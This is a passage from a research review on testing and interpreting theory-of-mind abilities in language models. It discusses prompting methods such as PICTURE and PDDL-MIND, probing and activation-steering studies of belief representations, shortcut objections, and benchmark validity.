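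Jeon and Lee turned the finding into a prompting method, PICTURE. The first prompt has the model reason step by step and write out what the character does and does not know, and a second prompt then extracts the answer. They compared PICTURE with the event-hiding methods on belief questions, scoring each question separately.

| GPT-4o (%) | ToMi, false belief | ToMi, true belief | FANToM, false belief | FANToM, true belief |
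|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 80.2 | 64.2 | 52.5 | 89.0 |
| Chain of thought | 83.3 | 70.5 | 76.8 | 85.4 |
| SimToM | 88.1 | 72.2 | 79.6 | 84.5 |
| PercepToM | 88.1 | 66.3 | 79.4 | 92.7 |
| PICTURE | 90.5 | 91.1 | 91.5 | 79.6 |

On ToMi, PICTURE improved both true-belief and false-belief scores, raising the true-belief score by 27 points. On FANToM, it lowered the true-belief score by more than nine points. Prompting GPT-4o to identify what a character does not know seems to lead it to find gaps in knowledge that are not there. PICTURE's overall accuracy on FANToM was 87.3%, compared with 84.1% for PercepToM, but nearly two thirds of the questions concern false beliefs. When true-belief and false-belief questions are weighted equally, both methods score about 86%.

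The researchers tried other instructions with GPT-3.5 on ToMi. The model got 83.5% of false-belief questions right with the standard instruction and 57.8% when they replaced it with "It's a beautiful day." When told to completely ignore what the character thinks, it still got 76.7%. Mentioning the character's thoughts may be enough to make the model more likely to choose the old container.

GPT-3.5 also made fewer mistakes about who knew what with PICTURE than with SimToM. In 50 false-belief questions, SimToM's filter kept events the character had missed in 18% of cases and removed events the character knew about in 30%. With PICTURE, the figures were 2% and 6%. Jeon and Lee attribute the difference to SimToM's strict output format, which requires the model to return an exact subset of the story. In line with this, when they made GPT-3.5 shorten a FANToM conversation after reasoning freely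 about it, its false-belief score dropped from 58.1% to 34.6%. Event hiding worked better for Jung and colleagues, perhaps because a program removed the events.

GPT-3.5 still made mistakes about perception with PICTURE. Jeon and Lee examined 50 ToMi questions it got wrong, and 80% of the answers misdescribed what the character knew. In one story, Emma is in the lounge when Alexander moves some peas, and she leaves afterwards. GPT-3.5 wrote that she had left before the move and so did not know about it.

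PICTURE appeared in August 2026, but its main experiments used Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The newest models in the additional tests were small open ones with 8 to 12 billion parameters, such as Qwen3-8B. The method helped those too, but it is unknown whether it would help the strongest models of 2026.

### Following a character's thoughts

*Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* introduced thought-tracing, which also keeps the whole text. A model divides the story into the character's actions and everything else, and describes what the character perceived at each point. It then writes four guesses about the character's thoughts. After each new action, it updates the guesses and rates how likely the action would be if each guess were true. The method drops guesses with low ratings, and the model finally answers using the text and a summary of the remaining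 guesses.

Removing only perception inference from the method lowered GPT-4o's score by 16.2 points on ParaphrasedToMi and its All score on FANToM by 17.0 points. Removing only the ratings lowered its ParaphrasedToMi score by 4.2 points and did not lower its FANToM score.

On ParaphrasedToMi, removing perception inference from thought-tracing erased almost all of the method's benefit. GPT-4o scored 59.5% without thought-tracing, 76.0% with the full method, and 59.8% with the method minus perception inference. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 54.8%, 74.3% and 54.8% in the same conditions, and Llama 3.3 70B showed the same pattern. Guessing at a character's thoughts thus helped very little unless the model first wrote down what the character perceived. On FANToM, GPT-4o kept part of its gain without perception inference, scoring 24.5% compared with 11.1% for no aid. This was 17 points below its score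 with the full method, but that difference amounts to only about nine question sets.

The researchers infer that models tend not to work out what characters perceive on their own when guessing those characters' mental states. This helps reconcile their result with Jung and colleagues' finding that models identify perceivers fairly well. A model may be able to identify who was in the room when a prompt asks for it, yet not use that information when asked where Alice will look.

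### Turning the text into formal actions

*Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* traces the weakness to an earlier step, when models read the events and track the state. The researchers built PDDL-MIND, which translates a story or conversation into the Planning Domain Definition Language, a formal language for describing actions and their effects. They wrote a fixed set of rules covering people, places, objects and utterances. For example, a person can pick up an object only if both are in the same place, and picking it up means the person has seen it.

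A language model translates the starting situation, then the events. An ordinary program carries out the actions one by one, skips any that the rules do not allow, and records the result. In a FANToM conversation, Kailey's trip to get a coffee would take her out of the conversation's location, so the program would then add Linda's remark about her golden retriever to the lists of what David and Sally have heard, but not to Kailey's. The language model uses a chain of thought to answer the question from this record.

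The researchers compared the full method with weaker versions on FANToM:

| Average accuracy on FANToM (%) | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, chain of thought | 40.5 |
| GPT-4o, chain of thought | 45.3 |
| PDDL-MIND, with the model writing its own rules | 69.7 |
| PDDL-MIND, fixed rules but no execution of the actions | 74.7 |
| PDDL-MIND, full method | 80.0 |

They argue that verified state tracking, in which a program executes the actions, closes most of the gap to human performance. But most of the gain on FANToM came from translating the conversation into formal actions, which raised the score by 29.4 points. Executing those actions added another 5.3. GPT-4o reached 70.9% with a different method, in which a model describes the state after each event without formal rules. Rewriting a conversation as a clear list of events seems to help far more than checking that the list is consistent.

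The comparison between PDDL-MIND and people is not valid because it uses two different kinds of score. The researchers list human accuracy on FANToM as 87.5% and call it an average over questions, but it is the students' All score. PDDL-MIND's 80.0% is an average over single questions, and the researchers do not give its All score. The same table lists 54.7% for thought-tracing, which is also an All score, so PDDL-MIND's apparent 25-point lead over thought-tracing means little.

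GPT-4o's result is also uncertain. The researchers say they used GPT-4o for the main results, where PDDL-MIND scores 80.0%, but a second table gives GPT-4o 78.5% and attributes the 80.0% to Kimi-K2, a Chinese open model. That difference is small, and the baseline of 45.3% is a larger concern. With a chain of thought, GPT-4o got 27.1% of the information-access questions right in this study, whereas in the thought-tracing study it got every such question right in 71.2% of sets. On the same questions, the share of sets answered entirely correctly cannot exceed the share of questions answered correctly, so the two studies must have prompted, sampled or marked the questions very differently. If the baseline is too low, the gain from PDDL-MIND is smaller than it looks.

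The gain also comes mostly from questions about who knows the information. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 27.1% to 72.9% on information access and from 25.9% to 76.6% on answerability. If the reported averages give equal weight to these and the belief questions, its accuracy on beliefs rose only from about 83% to 86%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose more, from about 68% to 91%.

The researchers also checked by hand 40 of the remaining errors on two other tests, which involve people moving around a house. They traced 13 to a faulty record and 27 to faulty reasoning about a correct one. They did not examine any FANToM errors, so it is unclear why PDDL-MIND still gets a fifth of that test's questions wrong.

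PDDL-MIND is also less specific to state tracking than its description suggests. Its record includes what each person has seen and heard, so the program also infers who perceived what. Some would say this record already tracks beliefs, at least in tests this simple. Either way, the experiment cannot show whether a model loses track of the conversation or follows it but overlooks that Kailey was away.

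### The step that most studies point to

The studies agree most about the step between working out what a character perceived and answering the question. Models often fail to account for a character's absence when the text contains newer information. GPT-4o could identify who had heard each remark in a FANToM conversation accurately enough for a program to use its labels, yet it almost never answered a whole set of questions correctly until the program deleted the remarks the character had missed.

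The two studies reached different conclusions about whether models are weak at perception inference itself. Jung and colleagues found models fairly good at it, while Jeon and Lee traced most of GPT-3.5's remaining errors to it. Model strength probably explains some of the difference, since GPT-3.5 was also too unreliable at labelling for Jung and colleagues to use it in PercepToM. Both studies tested an easy kind of perception, in which a character only has to be in the room to see what happens. The stories with glass boxes require a model to infer what someone would see on returning, and even strong models have failed them.

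The other point of dispute is state tracking. It cannot be the main obstacle in ToMi's false-belief stories, because models scored 97% or more when the events a character missed were deleted, though they still had to track the remaining events unaided. ExploreToM's longer stories better support PDDL-MIND's diagnosis, because models did worst there on questions that every character would answer the same way.

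None of these experiments tested its aid on o1 or o3-mini. At high effort, both models' errors on ParaphrasedToMi are mostly on questions about true beliefs. Event hiding could do little to prevent these errors, because a character who saw the object move has missed no events for a program to delete.

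## Looking for beliefs inside the model

When GPT-4o answers a FANToM question as if everyone had heard the whole conversation, researchers can't tell from the answer whether the model had no record of what the absent person believed, or had one and didn't use it. They can look for such a record in open models, because they can download these models and then read and change the numbers computed while the model processes a story.

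### Reading activity and changing it

A language model represents each token of a text as a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates them in a series of layers (80 in Llama-3-70B). In every layer, components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. The activations at the last token of a question must contain whatever the model needs to produce the next word.

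A probe is a small classifier that learns to read one property from the activations, such as whether Sally believes the marble is in the basket. A typical probe computes

$$\hat y=\sigma(w\cdot x+b)$$

where $x$ is the list of activations, $w$ has one weight for each number in the list, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Researchers fit $w$ and $b$ on stories with known answers and then test the probe on new stories.

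A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. The story contains everything needed to work out Sally's belief, and activations preserve much of the story, so a probe may pick up a pattern that plays no part in the model's answer. It may also detect something that usually accompanies the belief, such as the words "does not see".

To test whether the model uses the information, researchers need to change its activations and observe the answer, which is called a causal intervention. In activation patching, they run the model on two texts and replace some activations in one run with those from the other. If the answer changes as predicted, it depends on the replaced activations. In steering, they add the same list of numbers to the activations for every story to push the answers in one direction.

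### Noor's milk

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, probed Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on stories from BigToM. In one story, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. The story then states whether Noor sees the swap. Zhu and colleagues added a statement, such as that the pitcher contains almond milk, and trained probes on each attention head to detect whether the statement is true in the story and whether Noor believes it. They call the first the model's own belief, though it is a fact of the story.

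A probe on the best attention head predicted the facts with 97.8% accuracy. For Noor's belief, probes on most heads did no better than chance, but the best one reached 78.3%. A probe that used only the facts would be right about Noor's belief whenever she sees the swap and wrong whenever she doesn't. The best probe was right 80.7% of the time when she saw the swap and 76.2% of the time when she didn't, so it must have used more than the facts.

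Zhu and colleagues then steered the most informative heads while Mistral and a second model, DeepSeek-7B, answered questions about what characters believe. The last column for each model shows the share of stories for which the model answered correctly both when the character saw the change and when the character missed it.

| Correct answers (%) | Mistral: false belief | True belief | Both | DeepSeek: false belief | True belief | Both |
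|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 33 | 95 | 31 | 47 | 73 | 37 |
| Random direction | 33 | 97 | 32 | 49 | 72 | 40 |
| Towards "the character believes this" | 30 | 96 | 29 | 50 | 73 | 42 |
| Towards "the character believes this, but it is false" | 66 | 85 | 58 | 74 | 63 | 38 |

The probe for the character's belief could read that belief from the models, but steering along the direction it had learned had little effect on their answers. The direction that worked came from a probe trained on both properties at once. It may have worked partly by making the models favour whichever option was false in the story. In DeepSeek, the false-belief score rose and the true-belief score fell, while the share of stories with both answers right hardly changed. In Mistral, that share almost doubled. The steering was the same for every story, so it could not have supplied the information about whether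 Noor had seen the swap. Mistral must already have represented that information, but it had too little influence on the answers.

Zhu and colleagues also repeated the probing on ToMi. Most of the heads that were informative for BigToM were also informative for ToMi, with a correlation of 0.86. When the researchers steered Mistral on ToMi using the direction found on BigToM, its accuracy on false-belief questions rose from 63.8% to 71.0%, but its accuracy over all questions rose by only 1.9 points. If two fifths of the questions were about false beliefs, as in the sample that Wilf and colleagues used, accuracy on the rest fell slightly. The steering result is direct evidence that Mistral's answers on ToMi depend on these activations, but the effect is small.

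### Twelve models and some controls

*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) extended the probing to 12 models from the Llama-2 and Pythia families, using only BigToM. An earlier version appeared in 2024 as *Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models*. Probes read the facts almost perfectly from every model, often from the first layers. Characters' beliefs became readable only in the middle layers, and probes read them more accurately in larger models. Accuracy was about 80% for the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 but about 60% for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia. Training models to follow instructions or hold conversations also raised accuracy, by up to 29 points.

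As a control, Bortoletto and colleagues shuffled the labels at random and found that probes then scored at chance. They conclude that the original probes had read structured representations of belief rather than spurious correlations. The control is too weak for that conclusion, because no probe can predict random labels on new stories, even one that had relied on a surface pattern when the labels were real. A probe also read the facts with 95% accuracy from the smallest version of Pythia, which has 70 million parameters. This gives some reason to suspect a surface pattern, since so small a model seems unlikely to keep a reliable record of events. In Noor's story, the probe would only need to detect whether the statement names the milk that the story mentioned last.

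The readings of characters' beliefs were also fragile. They became less accurate when the researchers put ten random tokens before the statement, and even when the researchers specified that the statement referred to the end of the story. The readings of the facts stayed accurate.

For steering, Bortoletto and colleagues used the average difference between activations for right and wrong answers:

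$$v_l=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,\,c^+,\,c^-)\in D}\big(a_l(p,c^+)-a_l(p,c^-)\big)$$

Here $D$ is a set of stories $p$, each with a right answer $c^+$ and a wrong answer $c^-$, and $a_l$ gives the activations in layer $l$. Adding a multiple of $v_l$ raised the false-belief score of Llama-2-13B-chat from 56% to 94% and its true-belief score from 84% to 97%. Because both scores rose, steering did more than shift the model's preference toward one kind of answer. But it also improved answers about control stories in which the event, such as a musician starting to play, changes nothing. Steering may therefore have strengthened a general tendency to choose correct statements. The model could apply that tendency to beliefs only if it already distinguished true-belief from false-belief stories.

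### The lookback mechanism

These studies located information about beliefs but did not explain how a model gets from the story to an answer. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the steps in three models, mainly Llama-3-70B-Instruct. They wrote a new set of stories, CausalToM, because they needed questions that models answer reliably and stories in which they could change one detail at a time. In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and Carla then fills an opaque cup with coffee. The question is what one of them believes a container holds. Under the rules in the prompt, characters have beliefs only about what they did or observed, and otherwise the answer is "unknown".

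Suppose the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. According to Prakash and colleagues, the model proceeds as follows:

1. It marks each character, container and drink by order of appearance, so Carla is the second character and the cup is the second container.
2. At the word "coffee", it brings together the marks for Carla and the cup. At "beer", it does the same for Bob and the bottle.
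3. At the end of the question, it looks back for the drink whose marks match Carla and the cup. This gives "the second drink", but not yet "coffee".
4. It looks back again to find which word is the second drink, and answers "coffee".

The researchers call steps 3 and 4 lookbacks. In each, an attention head connects two copies of a mark that the model has already placed. One copy is beside information that may be needed, and the other is where that information is needed to answer the question.

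They tested the account by patching activations in 80 pairs of stories. To test the last two steps, they used a second story in which Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. The right answer there is "tea", the first drink. They copied the activations at the final token from this story into the original one. When they copied them after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, since by then it had already retrieved the word. When they copied them between layers 34 and 52, the model consistently answered "beer", which is not the right answer to either story. This makes sense if the activations at that stage represent "the first drink", because the first drink in the original story is beer.

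Experiments also supported the earlier steps. Swapping the activations at the two drinks made the model retrieve the wrong drink, most reliably in layers 33 to 38. Changing the marks on the characters and containers had this effect only when the researchers kept the activations at the drinks fixed. Otherwise, both copies of a mark changed together and still matched, as the account predicts.

The model uses a third lookback when the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions. It seems to create a mark for this relation and use it to fetch information about Carla when the question is about Bob. Patching the sentence about who can observe whom changed the answer from "unknown" to the right drink in layers 10 to 23, and patching the question did so after layer 31. In between, only patching both worked, which suggests that the model was matching two copies of the mark there. Prakash and colleagues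 think the information it fetches is Carla's own mark, but two characters are too few to settle this.

CausalToM is much simpler than ToMi. Nobody moves anything or holds a false belief, since a character either knows what a container holds or has no belief about it. This is closer to FANToM, where Kailey doesn't know the breed of Linda's dog. When neither character sees the other, "What does Bob believe the bottle contains?" has the same answer as "What did Bob put in the bottle?", so the first two lookbacks could be part of a general memory for who did what. Only the third depends on what a character observed, which the story states outright.

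The researchers also found preliminary evidence of the same steps in BigToM, which does include false beliefs. When they patched the sentence about whether the character noticed the change, the model's answer switched between the old and new states. But the model used different directions in its activations for BigToM than for CausalToM, so it seems to follow the same procedure on both sets of stories while encoding the information differently.

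### One slot for beliefs and facts

Steele and colleagues, whose stories about painted cups distinguished models of about 3 billion parameters from models of about 7 billion, also looked inside models as they read texts in which a belief conflicted with a fact. A typical text states that Anna believes the cup is blue but that it is really red. The model then has to complete a sentence about what Anna thinks or about the cup's actual colour. Both colours appear in the text and their order varies at random, so a model can't succeed by copying the only colour or repeating the last one. On questions about nested beliefs, a model with 3 billion parameters scored 94% when the text contained one colour but 28% when it contained two.

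The boundary between 3 and 7 billion parameters partly depends on how the researchers asked the questions. Given four worked examples, a model with 3 billion parameters correctly answered 87% of the questions about who saw which painter, regardless of the order. But the examples did not help it distinguish Anna's belief from the real colour.

The interventions used models with 7 and 14 billion parameters from three families. Steele and colleagues searched for a small set of directions in the activations that would change the colour in the answer when swapped between two texts. The directions they found for Anna's belief also controlled answers about the real colour, with 85 to 95% of their usual effect. They call this set a value slot, which holds "blue" without determining whether blue is the belief or the fact. In models without instruction training, largely the same slot held both beliefs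 stated in the text and beliefs the model had to infer from what a character saw.

The study shows why a probe is not enough to establish where a model separates belief from fact. At the colour words, a probe could tell with perfect accuracy whether a colour was Anna's belief or the fact, but the slot that controls the answer does not distinguish the two. The interventions indicate that the model chooses between them at the end of the question, in what the researchers call a router.

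To test the router, the researchers took a small part of the activations from a question about a belief in a different text, such as someone's belief that a hat is green, and put it into the question about the real cup. In every case, the answer changed from the real colour, red, to the believed colour, blue, and never to green. The transferred part therefore made the model answer according to the belief, without supplying a colour. A separate router for facts had the opposite effect. Removing the belief router from OLMo-2-7B reduced its accuracy on beliefs from 95.6% to zero, while removing a random set of directions of the same size had almost no effect.

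One check failed. Adding the belief router to a question that was already about a belief should have changed nothing, but it partly disrupted the Qwen models' answers. Steele and colleagues attribute this to the texts they took the router from.

Incomplete sentences that mentioned neither belief nor reality, such as "The cup is", were usually completed with the real colour. This suggests one way a model could record a belief correctly and still answer with the facts, as davinci-003 did on FANToM. The slot could hold what the character believes, but the router might not select it. Nobody has tested this explanation on FANToM, and Steele and colleagues did not use that test or ToMi.

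### Nested beliefs

Steele and colleagues also report preliminary results on second-order beliefs. In their main example, Ben thinks the cup is blue, Anna knows it is red, and the question is what Anna thinks Ben thinks. Qwen2.5-7B answered 9% of such questions correctly without instruction training and 94% with it. A prompt that led the version without instruction training through Ben's belief and then Anna's view of it raised its score to almost 100%, so the model could evidently combine the two when told how.

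In the instruction-trained model, first- and second-order beliefs shared a value slot. The directions for one controlled answers about the other with at least 90% of their usual effect. However, the example doesn't require much nesting, because a model can ignore Anna and report Ben's belief. You et al. count a question as solvable by this kind of shortcut when its answer matches the innermost character's belief. Stories about deception, in which the nested belief has its own colour, gave a stronger result. In these stories, the researchers found a separate router for nested beliefs, but only in one model with 14 billion parameters.

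A version with a moved object is more like ToMi. One character puts an object away and leaves, and another moves it. The question is where the second character thinks the first believes the object is. The instruction-trained Qwen model scored 97%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored between 57% and 65%, down from 88% on the questions about colours, and its answers mostly depended on the order in which the text mentioned the places.

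### A routine for templates?

Critics can object that a model may use such a mechanism for only one kind of story. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the results of patching can depend strongly on which stories and pairs researchers choose to compare. CausalToM has four templates, and Steele and colleagues used about as many. A model that reads thousands of words about Bob, Carla and their drinks in one fixed form might process them in a way it would never use for an ordinary conversation.

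One reply is that what the routine does matters more than how the model learned it. If a model connects Sally with what she saw, and retrieves that instead of the latest fact, it is tracking her belief, at least in simple stories, even if it learned the routine from texts with a similar structure.

Experiments can partly answer whether the routine is narrow, and the results are mixed. Steele and colleagues found that a router from sentences with "believes" also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced", in the one model they tested. Prakash and colleagues tried stories with three characters, three containers and three drinks. All three models succeeded when nobody saw anyone else, and Qwen2.5-14B used the same lookbacks as before. When the text specified who could observe whom, none of the models solved the task consistently. The part of the mechanism that matters most for belief, which uses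 what a character saw, therefore extends to a third character less readily than the part that stores who did what.

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, looked for a broader ability. They compared 48 open models on 22 theory-of-mind datasets and 16 datasets about pragmatics, the understanding of what speakers mean beyond their literal words. Scores on the two were moderately correlated (0.68), and theory-of-mind scores predicted pragmatics scores better than two general language tests did. The researchers also compared the models' activations for new stories, such as one in which Mia moves Tom's keys while he is out running, with their activations for control stories. They report suggestive evidence that models use some of the same mechanisms for both abilities. That would count against the idea that models rely on a routine that works only for stories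 about moved objects, but it does not show that the shared mechanisms track who saw what.

The reply also assumes that the model has identified what each character saw. In CausalToM and the painted-cup stories, the text supplies this information. In ToMi, a model has to infer it from a sentence about someone leaving, and in FANToM from a remark about getting coffee. Activation patching could test that inference. In the potato story, researchers could take the sentence where Abigail leaves the porch and replace its activations with those from a version where she stays. If the model tracks what she saw, its answer about where Abigail will look should change to the envelope, while its answer about where the potato was at the beginning should stay the same.

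## What a right or wrong answer can prove

OpenAI has not released the parameters of GPT-4o or o1, so outside researchers cannot patch or steer their activations. For models like these, the answers are almost the only evidence of whether the model tracks beliefs. An answer supports the claim that it does only if a model doing something simpler would probably have answered differently.

### Which results a shortcut can still explain

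According to the shortcut objection, some rule that ignores who knows what would have given the same answers as the model. A rule ignores who knows what if its answer stays the same when the only change to the story is which events a character witnessed. Examples are "always name the current container" and "always name the first container". A rule that checks whether Sally was in the room doesn't qualify, because its answer depends on what she witnessed.

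Nobody could refute this objection if it allowed any rule at all, because a long enough list of questions and answers would reproduce any score. Hu and colleagues compare this to a robot taking the mirror test. An animal passes that test if it touches a red dot on its forehead after seeing its reflection. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm whenever its camera detects a red dot, and the robot would pass without recognising itself. To make the objection testable, a critic has to name a rule and work out which answers it would produce for new stories.

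The table does this for five rules. In each case a character leaves the room, and someone moves an object from one container to another.

| Rule | Character missed the move | Character saw the move | Missed it, and the story does not use "exited" | Missed it, but returns to glass containers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the current container | wrong | right | wrong | right |
| Name the first container | right | wrong | right | wrong |
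| Look for "exited" before the move | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| Look for any departure before the move | right | right | right | wrong |
| Work out what the character has seen | right | right | right | right |

Only the first two rules ignore who knows what, and a model that is reliably right in the first two columns cannot be using either of those rules. The last two columns test how generally it tracks what characters know.

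If one character in a ToMi story missed the move, a rule that ignores the characters' names gets one of the two first-order questions wrong. About a fifth of the first-order questions in 2019 concerned false beliefs, so the rule could get at most about 80% of all first-order questions right. Such a rule can fully explain the relation network's score of about 79%, but not EntNet's score of about 86%.

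Averages over all question types are less informative, because the 2019 word-order rules reached 77.5% without using any names. Most of the small models that Lu and colleagues trained scored between 74% and 81% on ToMi, so their averages alone do not exclude a rule that ignores the characters. The fine-tuned GPT-3 model's score of 98.5% does exclude such a rule. Le and colleagues acknowledge that rules could solve ToMi, but those rules would have to take the characters into account. The GPT-3 model's failures on reworded stories and new plots suggest that it took the characters into account only in a narrow way.

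A rule that ignores what each character knows cannot explain the lopsided scores of o1 and o3-mini on ParaphrasedToMi either. Both models favoured the old container, but they chose it more often when the character had not seen the object moved.

FANToM's choice between two beliefs is easier to pass with a shortcut, since the right option is always the one based on less information. Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on FANToM's two-way questions, adding true-belief and factual questions to discourage shortcuts. Its accuracy on such questions rose from 27% to 91.5%. When asked to list who knows what, the untrained model was right 43% of the time with a chain of thought, and none of the seven trained models exceeded 45.9%. One trained only on stories about moved objects reached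 45.8%. If the FANToM training had taught the model to work out who knows what, its lists should have improved too. The untrained model could already produce correct lists, so unfamiliarity with the format cannot fully explain why they didn't improve.

Sarangi and Salam found a stranger result on Hi-ToM, a test with ToMi-like stories and questions up to the fourth order. After training on the first three orders, the model got 73.3% of first-order questions right and 94.2% of fourth-order ones. Working out nested beliefs takes more steps at each order, so accuracy should fall. The rise suggests that the model learned a pattern in how the program generates deeply nested questions. It also weakens the evidence from Lu and colleagues' models, whose skill carried over to fourth-order questions from the same program.

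Hu and colleagues also describe a shortcut based on general knowledge. If Anne leaves a fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom, a model may answer that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually there. ToMi chooses objects and containers at random, which confuses some human readers but protects well against this shortcut.

### Is it only state tracking?

*Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* argues that FANToM and similar tests mainly measure parsing (turning text into a sequence of events) and state tracking. It bases this on PDDL-MIND, which raised models' FANToM scores by giving them a record of the events kept by a program. If a model answers correctly once it has a reliable record, the researchers infer that it had lacked the record, not the ability to reason about beliefs.

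This inference is valid only if the record leaves the model to work out what the characters believe. PDDL-MIND's record lists what each person has seen and heard, so a model asked who knows the breed of Linda's dog would only have to compare the lists.

The program also relies on its designers' assumptions about perception. Under its rules, someone who enters a room sees the objects lying there, but sees inside a container only after opening it. ToMi's answer key follows a different rule for characters who return to a room, so the program's rules would resolve a dispute about what people can see before the model received the question.

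One comparison is more favourable to the researchers. When the program didn't execute the actions, the model presumably received no lists of what people had seen and heard, yet its FANToM score was only about five points lower. It could evidently work out much of who had heard what once the events were clear. The questions may still have something to do with belief, because the model had to answer them from the list of events.

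The researchers also argue more generally that when a test uses a few verbs that always have the same effects, its designers have built in an algorithm, and a model can pass by recovering it. Similarly, a program that records which computers were online when a message was sent could answer questions very like FANToM's, but nobody would say it understands minds.

One reply is that ordinary state tracking needs only a record of how things are now. To predict where Sally will look, a model must also keep and use a second record that stays the same when the marble moves. This is a minimal form of attributing a belief and reasoning from it. The comparison with computers does show how minimal it is, since such reasoning involves no desires, lies or reasons for believing something.

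The researchers accept that FANToM's All score measures something beyond state tracking. They say that answering every question about the same situation consistently is closer to belief reasoning. They also recommend that future tests vary what the same verb implies from story to story, so that a model cannot rely on one fixed set of effects.

### Predicting others and adapting to them

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call most theory-of-mind benchmarks for language models broken, because a model can answer questions about others without acting on its answers. They distinguish *literal* theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from *functional* theory of mind, the ability to adapt to them. Testers usually assume that a person who has the first also has the second. Someone who expects Abigail to look for the potato in the suitcase will, if asked to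 help her, tell her that the potato is in the envelope. Riemer and colleagues argue that testers cannot assume the same of a language model.

They had models play 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against a partner that always made the same move. A win earned 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Their measure of functional theory of mind is the average regret per round,

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r_t^{*}-r_t\right)$$

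where $T$ is the number of rounds, $r_t$ is the model's score in round $t$, and $r_t^{*}$ is the score of the best possible player. Against a partner that always plays rock, the best player always plays paper, and a player who chooses at random has an average regret of 1. The researchers also had each model predict its partner's moves, and calculated the regret it would have had if it had always played the best reply to its predictions.

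| Player | Partner's moves predicted correctly (%) | Regret if it had acted on its predictions | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple table-based program | 97.4 | 0.039 | 0.083 |
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8 | 0.048 | 0.971 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7 | 0.050 | 0.542 |
| DeepSeek R1, distilled to 32 billion parameters | 63.7 | 0.544 | 0.074 |

Llama-2 predicted its partner's moves almost perfectly but did little better than a random player. This is strong evidence that a model can predict what others will do without acting well on those predictions.

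The models' poor play is weaker evidence about theory of mind, because they struggled even when they didn't need to predict anything. When the prompt stated the partner's next move, Llama-3 70B had a regret of 0.238, higher than the 0.213 it had with an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt that did not reveal the move. A player who knows the partner will play rock and still does not play paper has trouble with choosing a move, not with understanding the partner. Riemer and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to reasoning over the long record of past rounds.

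Winning is equally weak evidence that a model is modelling its partner. The table-based program only learns which moves bring rewards, and it did better than almost every language model. The distilled R1 model did slightly better than the program, although it predicted the partner's moves poorly. It did worse against a partner that reacted to its moves, with a regret of 0.906. Riemer and colleagues accept that winning is weak evidence of modelling the partner, because they define the ability by the problem it solves and don't require a model of the partner's mind. The shortcut objection therefore applies to functional tests as well.

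Riemer and colleagues also respond to the objection that some users want only predictions and will make the decisions themselves. They agree that literal theory of mind may be enough for that, but add that people decide how much freedom to give a system partly by how reliable it seems, and good predictions can mislead them. They also concede that fine-tuning would easily solve these games, but reply that most companies do not retrain a model for each user, so the model has to adapt from the conversation alone.

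It is fair to call ToMi and FANToM "broken" as tests of whether a model will act sensibly around other people, because neither checks whether a model acts on its answers. The word is too strong if they are used to test whether a model can work out who knows what. FANToM's All score also measures whether a model's answers are consistent with one another, so consistency is not simply assumed, and Riemer and colleagues cite FANToM's results as similar in spirit to their own.

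Researchers have since used the distinction in new tests. *DialToM* (2026) uses it to separate retrospective from prospective questions about dialogue. *ToMAS* (2026), which examines failures in teams of language-model agents, cites evidence that frontier models can report a partner's beliefs and still score 0% on hard tasks that require acting on them. It also warns against blaming every such failure on poor theory of mind, because some come from the agents' tools or communication protocols.

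### Wrong answers that are not about belief

An answer can also be marked wrong because of the text's length, the question format or an error in the answer key. Critics need to rule these out before treating a wrong answer as a failure to model beliefs. The best check is to remove the difference in knowledge between characters while keeping everything else the same, as FANToM's control conversations do. GPT-4 Turbo chose the right belief much more often in those conversations, which is good evidence that it has a problem with beliefs in the others. But its All score was low even in the control conversations, so a low All score is not good evidence of that problem.

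QwQ-32B-Preview scored 0.0% on all of FANToM's strict measures, although it answered 90.0% of ParaphrasedToMi's true-belief questions correctly. A model would get the same zeros whether it could not track who heard what or could not produce an acceptable list.

Which wrong answers a model gives is also useful evidence, but only if the answer key is correct. According to ToMi's key, most people who read Sclar and colleagues' story about the apple made the classic error.

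How much the cause of a wrong answer matters depends on the purpose of the test. Hu and colleagues accept that a strict, demanding test can make sense for a product that could harm its users, because a model that fails the test is unsafe whatever the reason. For scientific questions about what a model can do, they recommend tests that isolate the ability.

### Tests that models may have read

ToMi has been public since 2019 and FANToM since 2023, so newer models may have been trained on either. The direct evidence is mixed. Chan and colleagues got models to reproduce whole ToMi items but nothing from FANToM, while *A Notion of Complexity for Theory of Mind via Discrete World Models* reports that GPT-3.5-Instruct reproduced portions of both. The results may differ because the models were trained on different text.

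The evidence is more convincing for ToMi, because a model could hardly guess a whole story's random names and containers. FANToM's conversations were generated by davinci-003, another OpenAI model, so GPT-3.5-Instruct might produce some similar wording without having been trained on them, though it would be hard to explain long word-for-word matches this way.

A model's ability to reproduce a test story doesn't show that it has learned the answers or that its score has benefited. Sap and colleagues generated new stories for their evaluation, so GPT-4 could not have memorised the ones on which it scored 59%. Its All score on FANToM in 2023 was also low, so memorisation could have raised it only slightly. Exposure to the test material is harder to rule out for newer models with high scores. Kim and colleagues suggest that such exposure may explain earlier successes on well-known psychological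 tests, but they offer this only as a possibility.

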